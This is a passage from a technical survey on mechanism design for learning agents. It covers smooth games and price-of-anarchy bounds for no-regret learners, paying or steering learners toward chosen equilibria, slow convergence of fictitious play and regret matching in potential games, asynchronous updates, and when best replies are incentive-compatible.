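Let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost in outcome s, let C(s) be the total, and let s\* be the outcome with the lowest total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if every outcome s satisfies

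Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s).

On the left, each agent in turn imagines switching to its part of the best outcome while everyone else stays put, and the sum adds up what they would pay. If s is a Nash equilibrium, then

C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s)
≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ)
≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s).

The first line is the definition of total cost. The second holds because no agent at an equilibrium gains by switching alone. The third follows from smoothness. If μ is less than 1, rearranging gives C(s) ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)]·C(s\*), which bounds the price of anarchy.

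Only the second line uses the assumption of equilibrium, and it considers just one deviation per agent, to the fixed action sᵢ\*. A no-regret learner does at least as well as every fixed action on average, so the second line also holds for the average of its play, apart from an error equal to its regret. The third line holds in every outcome the learners pass through. Their average total cost is therefore at most

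[λC(s\*) + r]/(1 − μ),

where r is the sum of their average regrets. As r falls to zero, learners who never settle get the same guarantee as agents at the worst Nash equilibrium. The guarantee holds even in smooth games that have no pure equilibrium.

### The bound of 5/2 for linear delays

Suppose each agent chooses a path through a network, and the delay on a link equals the number of agents using it. Consider a link that carries y agents in the best outcome and z in the current one. An agent that switched alone to its best-outcome path would find at most z + 1 agents on this link, counting itself. Since y agents have the link on their best-outcome paths, it adds at most y(z + 1) to the left side of the smoothness condition. It adds y² to C(s\*) and z² to C(s). The game is therefore (5/3, 1/3)-smooth if

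y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

for all whole numbers y and z. This is clear if y = 0. If y = 1, the right side exceeds the left by (z − 1)(z − 2)/3, which is never negative for a whole number z. If y is 2 or more, the gap is smallest at z = 3y/2, where it equals 11y²/12 − y, which is positive. The bound on total delay is then (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2 times the optimum. It also holds if each link has its own fixed delay and its own rate of increase.

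Some networks reach this bound. Suppose three agents each own two links, A and B. An agent can use its own two links, or it can use both of the other agents' A links and the next agent's B link. If all use their own links, each has a delay of 2. If all use the others' links, each has a B link to itself and shares each of two A links with one other agent, for a delay of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. An agent that switched back to its own links would be the third user of its A link and the second user of its B link, so its delay would still be 5. No agent gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and its delay is 5/2 times the optimum.

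The general bound is useless in the original two-link game because it only limits the total delay to 125 (5/2 times the best total of 50), and ten agents' total can never exceed 100. A direct argument gives a much tighter bound. Wherever the other nine agents are, the delays an agent would have on the two links add up to 11, so the better fixed link has an average delay of at most 5.5. A no-regret learner's average delay is therefore also at most 5.5, close to the 5 of an even split. With multiplicative weights, all ten agents can bring their expected average delay below 6.5 within 277 rounds, even though they all move at once and Kash and colleagues' theorem does not cover this game.

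### What the guarantee leaves out

Play can cycle even when every agent has low regret. Roughgarden gives an example with four agents and six links numbered 0 to 5. The agents use links 0, 2 and 4 in half of the rounds and links 1, 3 and 5 in the other half. In every round, two agents share one link and the other two have a link each. If the agents rotate through all such arrangements, each waits 1.5 on average and would also wait 1.5 on any fixed link. No agent has any regret, so the cycle can continue forever, even though all four could wait 1 by using separate links. Soleymani and colleagues cite a proof that multiplicative weights can behave chaotically in congestion games with very large populations.

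The guarantee covers the total cost averaged over time, so single rounds can still go badly. Tardos describes a bad correlated equilibrium in a game where each job chooses a machine and its cost is the number of jobs on that machine. With 100 jobs and 100 machines, a coordinator picks ten jobs and one machine at random in every round, sends those ten jobs there and gives every other job its own machine. A job's cost is 10 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.9 on average. Its average cost would be 1.99 if it always used the same machine, so no job has regret, but one machine is badly overloaded in every round.

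Some good equilibrium bounds don't extend to learners. When each agent uses just one of several parallel links with linear delays, the worst pure equilibrium costs at most 4/3 of the optimum. No smoothness argument can prove this bound, because a bound proved that way would also apply to mixed equilibria, which can be worse in these games. In games where agents build a network together, a single agent's deviation may disconnect the network and make everyone's cost infinite, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition.

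### Choosing a smooth mechanism

A designer who accepts these limits can still choose a mechanism that satisfies the smoothness condition with good constants. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) adapts the condition to mechanisms with payments. A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if, whatever the agents' values and current actions, they have deviations whose payoffs add up to at least λ times the best possible welfare minus μ times the current revenue. Average welfare is then at least λ/max(1, μ) times the best possible.

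For example, in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, no-regret bidders achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible welfare. Suppose the bidder who wants the item most values it at v, and the highest competing bid is p. This bidder could draw a random bid x between 0 and 0.63v with probability density 1/(v − x). A winning bid of x earns v − x, which cancels the density, so the expected payoff is at least 0.63v − p. A no-regret bidder earns at least this much on average. The other bidders do at least as well on average as if they had always bid zero, so they do not lose money. The seller receives the highest bid, which is at least p. Welfare, the sum of payoffs and revenue, is therefore at least 0.63v on average. Neither the seller nor the bidders need to know anyone else's value.

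Sellers on the Internet control only their own auctions, while their customers bid in many. Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that smoothness still gives guarantees for the whole market. The 63% guarantee holds when sellers run first-price auctions at the same time, provided that owning one item never makes another more valuable. The guarantee falls to about 32% when the auctions take place one after another and each buyer wants only one item. This weaker guarantee covers correlated equilibria but not coarse correlated ones, so bidders need a stronger form of no-regret learning, in which a bidder could not have gained much by consistently replacing one action with another.

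The mechanism with the best smoothness guarantee may not be the easiest to learn. In Parkes's experiments, simple learners came close to bidding truthfully in the second-price auction, but that auction is not smooth. Suppose one bidder values an item at 10 and bids 0, while another values it at 1 and bids 11. The second bidder wins and pays nothing, and the first would have to pay 11 to win. This is an equilibrium with a tenth of the best possible welfare. If bidders never bid above their values, the second-price auction again guarantees at least half of the best possible welfare.

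The 50% guarantee for machines that cover sites and receive their marginal contributions also applies to no-regret learners. Because the game is smooth, they get at least 50% of the maximum welfare on average, even if they never reach an equilibrium. In games where a smoothness argument proves that equilibria are fully efficient, the agents may not have to settle for a weaker equilibrium. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) shows that some no-regret rules approach Nash equilibrium in these games.

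### Paying learners to reach a chosen equilibrium

A designer who cares which equilibrium the agents reach can pay them while they learn. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches the agents' actions and can pay but not fine them. The mediator picks a pure Nash equilibrium as its target. Payoffs in the game lie between 0 and 1. An agent that plays its part of the target receives a small bonus α if everyone else does too, and 1 + α if anyone does not.

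Suppose two agents choose between an old protocol and a new one. The old protocol always earns 0.5, while the new one earns 1 if both use it and 0 if only one does. Both agents could stay with the old protocol forever. With α = 0.1, the payments change their payoffs as follows:

| Own choice | Other uses old | Other uses new |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New, without payments | 0 | 1 |
| New, with payments | 1.1 | 1.1 |

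Each agent now does better with the new protocol, whatever the other agent does. Once both use it, the mediator pays each only 0.1 per round, because it no longer has to compensate either agent for the other's choice.

In general, an agent loses at least α whenever it departs from the target. If its total regret, counting the payments, is at most R, it departs at most R/α times. The average payment to an agent over T rounds is therefore at most α + nR/(αT), where the second term covers the rounds in which any of the n agents departs. Setting α = √(nR/T) makes this bound 2√(nR/T). If R grows as √T, the bound falls in proportion to T^(−1/4), and so does the share of rounds in which any agent departs.

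The average payment per round falls slowly, but the total keeps rising. With two agents and R = √T, the bound on payments to each agent is 0.28 per round after 10,000 rounds, or about 2,800 in total. After 160,000 rounds it is 0.14 per round, or about 22,600 in total. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer every learner whose regret may grow as √T. Such learners can keep returning to the old equilibrium until the budget runs out, without exceeding their allowed regret.

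Learners with constant regret don't have this allowance. In the protocol example, the mediator can set α to zero and still leave the new protocol ahead by 0.5 in every case. If regret never exceeds a constant R, each agent departs at most 2R times, so total payments stay bounded however long play lasts. The 2026 learning rules could therefore make steering much cheaper when the target beats every alternative by a clear margin.

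The mediator must see what every agent does, know a bound on the agents' regret, and know enough about their payoffs to be sure that the target is an equilibrium. If the target is not an equilibrium, the mediator has to keep paying. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) relaxes the last requirement by having the designer learn the payoffs from how no-regret agents respond to payments. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the designer steers agents while refining its estimates of what they want.

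Games with several moves are harder to steer, because the mediator sees only the moves that agents make, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed cap on the payment per round works in all such games. Steering is possible if the cap can grow with the number of rounds, T, but the guaranteed bound on the average payment then falls only as T^(−1/8). To reach a mixed equilibrium, the mediator may also have to advise each agent privately on what to play, as the coordinator does in a correlated equilibrium.

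In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019) instead calculate incentives in advance. Their designer simulates the agents, lets them learn under one set of modified rewards, measures the result and tries another set. In one test, the incentives led 2,000 simulated agents to spread over an area in almost exactly the target distribution. In another, based on a part of London's road network with 8 junctions and 13 roads, the designer tried 150 sets of tolls and found three roads where tolls relieved congestion.

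The designer needs to know the agents' goals, or a good approximation of them, to run the simulation. The theory also covers only potential games and their extension to situations that change over time, because the simulated agents have to converge before the designer can judge a toll. The approach therefore depends on a well-behaved class of games as much as the design argument does.

### Steering through play or expectations

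An agent that cannot pay anyone may still be able to steer the learners. In *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, Zhang, Du and Dong (2026) consider a controller, a player that knows the game and the learning rule and acts only through its own strategy. The learners update in continuous time, using rules from a no-regret family that includes multiplicative weights.

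In rock-paper-scissors, a controller that plays each action a third of the time makes all the learner's actions equally good, so the learner's strategy stays where it is. If the controller plays scissors slightly more often, the learner moves towards rock and away from paper. The controller can combine such changes to lead the learner to any strategy that gives every action some probability, and then hold it there.

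For a single learner, Zhang, Du and Dong prove that this works exactly when two conditions hold. The controller must have a strategy that uses all its actions and makes the learner indifferent among its own actions. Small changes to that strategy must also let the controller shift the learner's relative payoffs in every direction. For several learners, they give only sufficient conditions.

A learner with a dominant action can never be indifferent between its actions, so a controller in the prisoner's dilemma cannot lead it to cooperate. The games that are easiest to learn are therefore among those a controller cannot steer. In a large anonymous game, a single controller also has too little influence on payoffs to steer quickly. Where steering works, any participant that understands the learning rule can use it, including one that wants to exploit the others.

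In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*, Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025) steer agents by shaping what they expect of one another. A coordinator chooses a target and gives each agent a conjecture, a formula that predicts how the others will respond to that agent's action. Each agent then solves a separate optimization problem, so the agents don't need rounds of mutual adjustment. Morri and colleagues prove that suitable conjectures exist under fairly general conditions, and that the agents' choices match the target if each agent's problem, given its conjecture, has no false optimum. At the target, the conjectures correctly predict what the others do.

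These conjectures may be wrong everywhere else. Suppose two agents contribute to a project, and each earns the sum of the contributions minus half the square of its own contribution. In the Nash equilibrium both contribute 1 and earn 1.5, but if both contributed 2 they would earn 2. The coordinator tells each agent that the other will match whatever it gives. Both then choose 2, and the prediction comes true. But an agent that tried contributing 1 would find that the other still gives 2, and would earn 2.5. Morri and colleagues also propose a stricter test that compares conjectures with actual best replies. This conjecture would fail it, since the other agent's best reply is always 1. Agents that learn by experimenting would soon discover that the conjecture is false, so the method suits agents that compute their actions from a model and do not test it.

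### What the designer must know, pay and promise

| Approach | What the designer must know | What it pays | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved game | A range of preferences that includes the agents' own | Fewer possible designs, and sometimes lower welfare | Play close to an equilibrium |
| Smooth mechanism | That the condition holds for all likely preferences | The welfare lost in the worst case, such as 37% | Good average welfare, even if play never settles |
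| Payments during learning | A target equilibrium, a bound on regret and every agent's actions | Little per round, but a growing total in general | The target in almost all rounds |
| Play in a fixed game | The whole game, the learning rule and the learners' current strategies | Its own payoff while steering | Any strategy that uses all actions, in suitable games |
| Designed expectations | Every agent's objective | Nothing, if the agents believe the conjectures | The target, until agents test their conjectures |

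Steering agents with payments is close to designing the game. When each agent makes a single choice per round, the payments make the target action dominant, so the agents end up learning a dominance-solvable game. Zhang and colleagues show that this is possible in any such game with a pure equilibrium, at an average cost that falls towards zero. In games with several moves, payments based only on the moves that agents make cannot always make the target dominant at a vanishing average cost, so Zhang and colleagues use a different argument. Someone must still find the target equilibrium, which may be intractable if the game has only mixed equilibria. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the mediator advise the agents, because the mediator can compute the best equilibrium with advice in time polynomial in the size of the game.

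Smooth mechanisms are the stronger alternative, since they require the least knowledge and let agents use any no-regret rule. The designer still chooses the game, but for its effect on welfare rather than for convergence. Whether good average welfare is enough depends on the system. A company that auctions millions of advertising slots a day can accept some bad rounds, but a power grid operator cannot, because a single overload may cut off the supply.

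## Are the games designers choose really easy to learn?

A designer is unlikely to get a game that is easy to learn by chance. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) reports Wiese and Heinrich's result that, among games with random payoffs, the share in which best replies reach a pure equilibrium falls to zero as the number of agents or actions grows. Kash and colleagues argue that designed games are different, citing models of TCP congestion control, Internet routing between providers and cost sharing in which best replies converge. But even in such a game, agents who learn by trial and error may fail to reach the equilibrium, or may reach it too slowly to be useful.

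### When mistakes and experiments get in the way

Kash and colleagues' theorem covers games that are large, anonymous and continuous. They also built games that each lack one of these properties.

In the first, three agents each choose a number from 0 to k. If all three choose the same number x below k, each agent's best reply is x + 1, so they climb until all three play k, which is an equilibrium. A single mistake sends them back to the bottom. If all three should play 4 but one plays 5, the other two reply with 0, and two stages later all three play 1.

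| k | Stages with perfect best replies, about | Stages for learners, average of ten runs | Stages predicted if someone errs in 7% of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7.0 | 5 |
| 9 | 11 | 19.3 | 13 |
| 19 | 21 | 39.5 | 42 |
| 29 | 31 | 102.7 | 103 |
| 39 | 41 | 246.6 | 228 |

Kash and colleagues label the learners' figures as rounds but discuss them as stages. At k = 39, a stage lasts 4,000 rounds, so the learners needed almost a million rounds.

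The last column comes from a simple model in which some agent errs in a fraction p of stages. Completing a climb of k steps without an error then takes ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1)/p stages on average. This grows exponentially with k, and Kash and colleagues conjecture that the true learning time does too. With 80 actions, the model predicts about 4,400 stages, compared with about 81 for perfect best replies.

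Learning fails in this game because it is small, so one agent's mistake completely changes what the others should do. Adding agents does not help if a few of them still determine everyone's payoff. Kash and colleagues divided a large population into three groups and gave every member of a group the payoff that one particular member would receive in the three-agent game. Payoffs then depend on which agents take which actions, so the game is not anonymous, and mistakes by three agents can again undo everyone's progress.

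The third game is large and anonymous but not continuous. Action 0 always pays 1. Action 1 pays 10 if the other agents all choose the same action, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise. If agents start evenly split and play perfect best replies, they all choose action 0 in the next round. Because they now agree, they then all switch to action 1 and stay there.

Stage learners keep experimenting, so they rarely agree completely. In the simulations, each agent departed from its base action about 2.5% of the time. The middle columns below follow from that rate.

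| Agents | Chance that no other agent is experimenting | Average payoff from action 1 when all the others share a base action | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8.0 | Agents settle on 1 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.8 | Most stay at 0, and a few try 1 in alternate stages |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 100 billion | almost 0 | Essentially all stay at 0 |

The calculation is the same if the shared base action is 1, so 1,000 learners would leave the equilibrium even if the designer started them there. The designer could fix this game by giving a payoff of 10 whenever at least 90% of the others agree. The payoff would still jump at 90%, but ordinary experiments would rarely cause the jump.

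### Potential games can take exponentially long

Engineers who design payoffs often choose potential games, because every sequence of improving moves must end. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) gives a recent example, a game for relieving crowded airspace in which best replies reach a pure equilibrium in a finite number of steps. For some parameter values, the convergence theorem requires agents to avoid moves that create new overloads, and the equilibrium may still contain overloads.

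Learning that ends after a finite number of steps can still take far too long. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues studied a simple mechanism in which users choose paths through a network and split the cost of each link equally with everyone else who uses it. This is the Shapley rule, and it always produces a potential game. With two users, best replies reach an equilibrium in polynomial time. With k users they can take exponential time, because in some networks the users' moves imitate a binary counter with k digits, which passes through more than a billion values when k is 30. Anshelevich and colleagues left open whether a better order of moves could always avoid the delay.

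The designer of this mechanism sets the cost-sharing rule but may not choose the network or the places that users want to connect. A sensible rule can therefore produce a game that learning agents solve slowly if the network or the users' desired connections are unfavorable.

A better algorithm may not help either. Anshelevich and colleagues report a 2004 result by Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar on congestion games, in which the delay on each link depends on how many agents use it. Finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete when agents travel between different pairs of places. PLS is the class of problems where the goal is to find a solution that no small change would improve, and each change is easy to check. An efficient algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would make every problem in the class efficiently solvable, but nobody has found one. An efficient algorithm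 does exist for congestion games in which all agents start from the same place.

Changing the payoffs can also remove the delay. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) describes games in which all agents have the same payoff and best replies can take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium from some starting points. Two agents can together unlock a large reward for everyone, plus a bonus for each agent who joins a particular side. Neither can unlock it alone, so if both start with the wrong action, neither has a reason to change. But if each allows for a tiny chance that the other will choose the right action by mistake, both switch to it. The other agents then join that side, and play reaches an equilibrium in polynomially many steps. The possibility of mistakes makes learning faster in this game, unlike in the three-agent climb.

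### Approximate equilibria are easier, but not for every rule

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by accepting a small error. Suppose n agents with payoffs between 0 and 1 take turns, and each moves only when it gains more than ε. Each move then raises the potential by more than ε. The potential can vary by at most n across the game, because changing each agent's action at most once turns any outcome into any other, and each change alters the potential by at most 1. The agents therefore stop after at most n/ε moves. With 1,000 agents and an error of 0.01, that is at most 100,000 moves, or an average of 100 per agent.

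Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) point out this bound in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, but they also show that finding an equilibrium to within an exponentially small error can require at least 2^(c√n) bits of communication for n agents with two actions each, where c > 0 is a constant. Agents who learn from play send few bits per round, so they would need almost as many rounds. The result covers mixed equilibria and also holds for congestion games. *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) had already considered finding a pure equilibrium in such games, which also requires exponential communication. These bounds matter when a designer needs an exact equilibrium, but not when an error of 1% is acceptable.

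The error in the n/ε bound is a fraction of the largest possible payoff, which may be too large for some agents. If delays can reach 100 minutes, a 1% error allows a driver to keep taking a two-minute route when a one-minute route is available. The designer could instead require that no agent can reduce its own delay by more than a given percentage. But Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026) report in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* that this makes the problem PLS-complete again for congestion games in general.

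The n/ε bound also assumes that agents respond to current play, and agents with long memories can be much slower. In fictitious play, each agent best-responds to the average of the others' past play. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, studied games like the one below, where one agent picks a row, the other picks a column, and both earn the number in the cell.

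| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs rise along a spiral from 1 in the bottom left corner to 11 at the only equilibrium. Agents who start in that corner and take turns playing best replies reach the equilibrium in ten moves. Under fictitious play, they first reach it in round 2,552,449, or after about a month at one round per second, even if they break every tie in favour of the new action.

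The delay comes from the totals the agents accumulate. For example, when the column player settles on column 5, row 4 yields 8 per round and row 2 yields 7. But row 2 already has a total of 3,186, and row 4 gains on it by only 1 per round, so the row player takes 3,186 rounds to switch. Each later step takes roughly eight to ten times as long as the one before. With eight actions each, the agents would need about 59 billion rounds. In general, the time grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, where n is the number of actions.

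This affects joint strategy fictitious play, a rule that engineers recommend for potential games. With two agents, it is ordinary fictitious play, except that agents occasionally repeat their last action, and there is little reason to expect the repetition to make it faster.

*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* mentions a theorem by Swenson, Murray and Kar that best replies converge exponentially fast in almost every potential game. The theorem seems to contradict these results, but its process runs in continuous time, and it bounds the remaining error only up to a constant that depends on the game. When that constant is large, convergence can still take a very long time.

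### Forgetting makes learning faster

Some no-regret rules have the same problem. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of regret matching. Both choose each action with probability proportional to its accumulated regret and ignore actions whose regret is negative. The newer version, regret matching+, also resets negative totals to zero after every round.

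Suppose an action does worse than the agent's actual play by 1 in each of 1,000 rounds, then better by 1 in each round after that. Under the original rule, its total has fallen to −1,000, so the agent ignores it for another 1,000 rounds. Under regret matching+, the agent can start using it after one round.

In some two-player games where both players have the same payoff, regret matching takes exponentially many rounds in the number of actions to reach even a rough equilibrium. Regret matching+ reaches an error of ε in any potential game in order 1/ε⁴ rounds. In some potential games, regret matching reaches an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in order 1/ε² rounds but takes exponentially many rounds in 1/ε to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. This delay need not concern a designer who only wants the welfare guarantee of a smooth game, because that guarantee also applies to coarse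 correlated equilibria.

*(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a family of no-regret rules that includes multiplicative weights can also be slow. In two-player potential games with m actions each, these rules can take at least 2^(cm log m) rounds to reach an approximate equilibrium, for some constant c > 0, even if the allowed error shrinks only as a power of m. With n agents and two actions each, fictitious play can take at least 2^(c·2ⁿ) rounds, which is doubly exponential in n. If agents take turns and change strategy only for a sufficient gain, any no-regret rule reaches an approximate equilibrium with error at most ε, but the upper bound on the number of rounds is still exponential in 1/ε².

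These worst cases disprove the general claim that simple learning rules are quick in well-behaved games, though few designers would set a spiral game on purpose. In a potential game, a designer also has to consider which rule the agents use, and should prefer one that discards old payoffs, as stage learners do at the end of every stage.

### Agents that update at different times

Real agents do not share a clock. In the two-link game, agents can switch back and forth forever if they always update at the same time, but they settle if they take turns.

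Aaron Jaggard, Michael Schapira and Rebecca Wright proved in 2011 that this danger is general. If each agent follows a fixed rule that responds to the others' recent actions, and the system has at least two stable outcomes, then some timing of the updates prevents play from settling, even though every agent keeps getting turns. Many useful games have more than one equilibrium. The two-link game does whenever an even split is stable, because agents on different links can swap places to form another equilibrium.

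The theorem shows only that a bad timing exists. Suppose only two agents use the two links and both start on the same one. If each independently updates with probability 1/2 in every round, there is a 1/2 chance per round that exactly one updates, so they settle after two rounds on average. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* reports a similar contrast in games with random payoffs. In large two-player games, players who take turns best-responding in a fixed order rarely reach a pure equilibrium, even if one exists. But when players move in random order, they reach one with high probability as the number of players grows. A designer who cannot synchronise agents can therefore have them wait random lengths of time before they update.

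Even with randomness, agents that update at very different average speeds can settle on an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium, as the slow players in Greenwald's simulations did.

### Joining systems that work separately

Different organisations often design different parts of a network. Suppose one company's scheduler moves its traffic to whichever of two links another company's security scanner is not using, while the scanner moves to whichever link carries the traffic. Either program would settle in one move if the other stayed put, but when both can move, they never settle because each one's move makes the other move.

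In *Game Couplings*, Balcan, Constantin and colleagues studied a general version of this problem. They divided agents into groups that each play a potential game when the other groups' actions are fixed. This condition does not guarantee that the whole system is a potential game, or even that it has a pure equilibrium. Every two-player game meets the condition, since each player alone forms a trivial potential game.

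The whole system is a potential game exactly when a smaller game between the groups is also a potential game. In the smaller game, each group acts as a single player whose payoff is its own potential. The designers can therefore test for this by comparing the groups' potentials, but they must reveal those potentials to one another.

A weaker condition still guarantees that some sequence of improving moves leads to an equilibrium from any starting point. Roughly, once one group of agents has settled, another group's improving moves must not undo the first group's progress. Balcan and colleagues use this condition to show that the guarantee holds for some congestion games even when they include malicious agents who seek out crowded resources.

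Balcan and colleagues also give an example where combining different agents helps. In an aggregation game, agents choose places in a network and want connections to places that others occupy. Some agents also value connections to empty places, to differing degrees. Balcan and colleagues prove that improving moves eventually end in every such mixture. Earlier work had shown that a balanced mixture can have much better equilibria than a population of identical agents.

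When systems are combined, welfare guarantees are easier to preserve than convergence. If each group's game satisfies its own smoothness condition, the group's average cost stays within a fixed multiple of the best it could achieve given what the other groups do, however they behave.

### How well do classes predict which rule works?

In *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers*, Sun, Ma and Mguni (2026) tested several update rules, including best reply, fictitious play and several gradient methods, on 35,804 two-player games with three actions each. No rule was best for every game, and the best one could change sharply between similar games.

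Sun and colleagues scored each rule by how much the players could still gain by changing strategy over the whole run, so lower scores are better. On games held back for testing, the best single rule scored 0.0360, and choosing the best rule separately for each game scored 0.0273. A neural network that took each game as input and mixed the rules accordingly scored 0.0291, closing 79% of the gap between those two scores. An equal mixture of all the rules scored 0.0486, worse than the best single rule.

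The researchers also measured how closely each game resembled a potential game, a zero-sum game and several other types. These measures were a poor substitute for the payoffs themselves when the network chose rules. A designer therefore cannot assume that rules suited to a well-behaved class of games will also suit games close to that class.

The study has limited bearing on large systems because its games are tiny, and Sun and colleagues chose them to cover many types rather than to represent the games people build. The network also takes both players' payoffs as input, so it is more useful to a designer who knows the game than to learning agents that don't know it.

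### Which restrictions make learning fast

Potential games are quicker to learn if they are also symmetric, meaning all agents have the same options and costs. Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair proved this for congestion games with bounded jumps, where adding one user multiplies a resource's delay by at most α. For example, α is 2 if the delay equals the number of users.

Suppose agents move only to cut their own cost by more than a fraction ε, and the agent with the largest percentage saving always moves first. If this agent currently pays c, no other agent can be paying more than αc. Such an agent could copy the mover's choice at no more than α times the mover's new cost, so it would have had the larger percentage saving. The mover therefore pays at least 1/(αn) of the total cost, and its saving is more than ε/(αn) of that total. The potential never exceeds the total cost, so each move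 reduces it by at least the fraction ε/(αn). The number of moves is at most

(αn/ε) × ln(starting potential / lowest potential).

If 100 agents all start on one of two links and ε = 10%, the bound is about 1,370 moves, but the agents stop after 47.

Michou and colleagues studied symmetric congestion games in which all agents learn at once and see only the costs and loads of the resources they use. They wanted the agents to reach the equilibrium in which everyone randomises in the same way, but ordinary learning tends to move away from it. Suppose ten agents use link 1 half the time on average, but one of them uses it 60% of the time. The other nine then use link 1 slightly less than half the time on average, so that agent expects a delay of 5.4 on link 1 and 5.6 on link 2, and it shifts further towards link 1.

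To correct this, each agent adds a penalty for differing from the average. With a penalty rate of 2, the agent treats the delays as 5.6 and 5.4, so it moves back towards the others. It can estimate the average from the loads it sees. Michou and colleagues proved that the most an agent can expect to gain by deviating then shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/3) after t rounds, so halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many rounds. The constants in this bound grow only polynomially in the numbers of agents and resources. In the two-link game, agents reach the coin-flipping equilibrium, which is slightly worse than an even split.

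Dominance-solvable games have a simpler guarantee. If n agents have k actions each and all play exact best replies at once, they settle on a single outcome within n(k − 1) rounds. They never choose an action that is always worse than another against the actions still in play, so each round permanently eliminates at least one action, and at most n(k − 1) can be eliminated before one outcome remains. The same bound holds for supermodular games with one equilibrium, because each round of best replies brings the highest and lowest actions still in play closer together until they meet.

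Agents can learn large anonymous games even faster. For such games with two actions, Yakov Babichenko designed a best-reply process that reaches an approximate equilibrium in order n log n steps, where n is the number of players. In Kash and colleagues' stage learning, all agents update at once, and the number of stages they need does not grow with the number of agents.

| Restriction | How agents behave | Guarantee |
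|---|---|---|
| Potential game, exact equilibrium | Best replies in turn | They stop, but may need exponentially many moves |
| Potential game, error of ε | Best replies in turn, for gains above ε | At most n/ε moves |
| Symmetric congestion game with bounded jumps, relative error of ε | Largest percentage saving moves first | Order αn/ε moves, times a logarithm |
| Dominance-solvable, or supermodular with one equilibrium | Exact best replies, all at once | At most n(k − 1) rounds |
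| Contractive, with factor ξ | Exact best replies, all at once | Distance to equilibrium falls by at least a factor of ξ per round |
| Large, anonymous and continuous, with a unique best reply at the start and wherever all agents agree | Stage learning | About k stages, for any number of agents |

Kash and colleagues' standard is that the number of rounds should grow more slowly than the number of agents. The bounds for potential, dominance-solvable and supermodular games do not meet it, though they may be good enough for a system with a few dozen agents. A contractive game meets it if ξ stays well below 1 as agents join. A large anonymous game meets it if best replies converge and each stage can stay short, which requires payoffs that change gradually and clear differences between good and bad actions.

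## Will self-interested agents keep to the learning rule?

A learning rule that converges quickly is of little use to a designer if agents gain by abandoning it. Greenwald's slow player learned by trial and error to lead its opponent away from the Nash equilibrium, raising its own payoff from 1 to 2. An agent that knows its opponent's rule can do the same on purpose by choosing one action and never changing it. Agents can therefore gain by departing from the learning rule the designer expects, even when the game belongs to a well-behaved class.

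### When best replies are also the best policy

In *Best-Response Mechanisms* (2011), Noam Nisan, Michael Schapira, Gregory Valiant and Aviv Zohar asked when an agent does best by always playing best replies if all the others do too. In *Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (2012), Ferraioli and Penna restated the 2011 paper's theorem and examined what happens when agents make mistakes.

The first of the theorem's two conditions is that repeatedly deleting actions that are never a best reply leaves a single outcome. All dominance-solvable games meet this condition. Best replies then converge to that outcome whatever order the agents move in, even if they all move at once. The bound of n(k − 1) rounds for dominance-solvable games still holds, as long as every agent moves at least once per round.

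The second condition, a "clear outcome", concerns incentives. For each agent, there must be an order of deletions in which, when the agent's own turn first comes, the equilibrium is the best of all the remaining outcomes for that agent. Ferraioli and Penna give a small example, shown here with one payoff set to 20 and the row player's payoffs listed first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 22, 1 | 1, 0 |
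| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 20 |

The row player always does better with Top, so it deletes Bottom first. The column player then prefers Left, so the equilibrium is Top and Left. All four outcomes are still possible when the row player deletes Bottom, and the equilibrium pays it 22, the most it can earn in any of them. The column player would prefer to earn 20, but that outcome requires Bottom, which has already been deleted when its turn comes, and Left gives it the better of the two remaining outcomes. Greenwald's game fails this test. Its row player also has to delete first, but the best outcome for it at that point pays 3, while the equilibrium pays 1.

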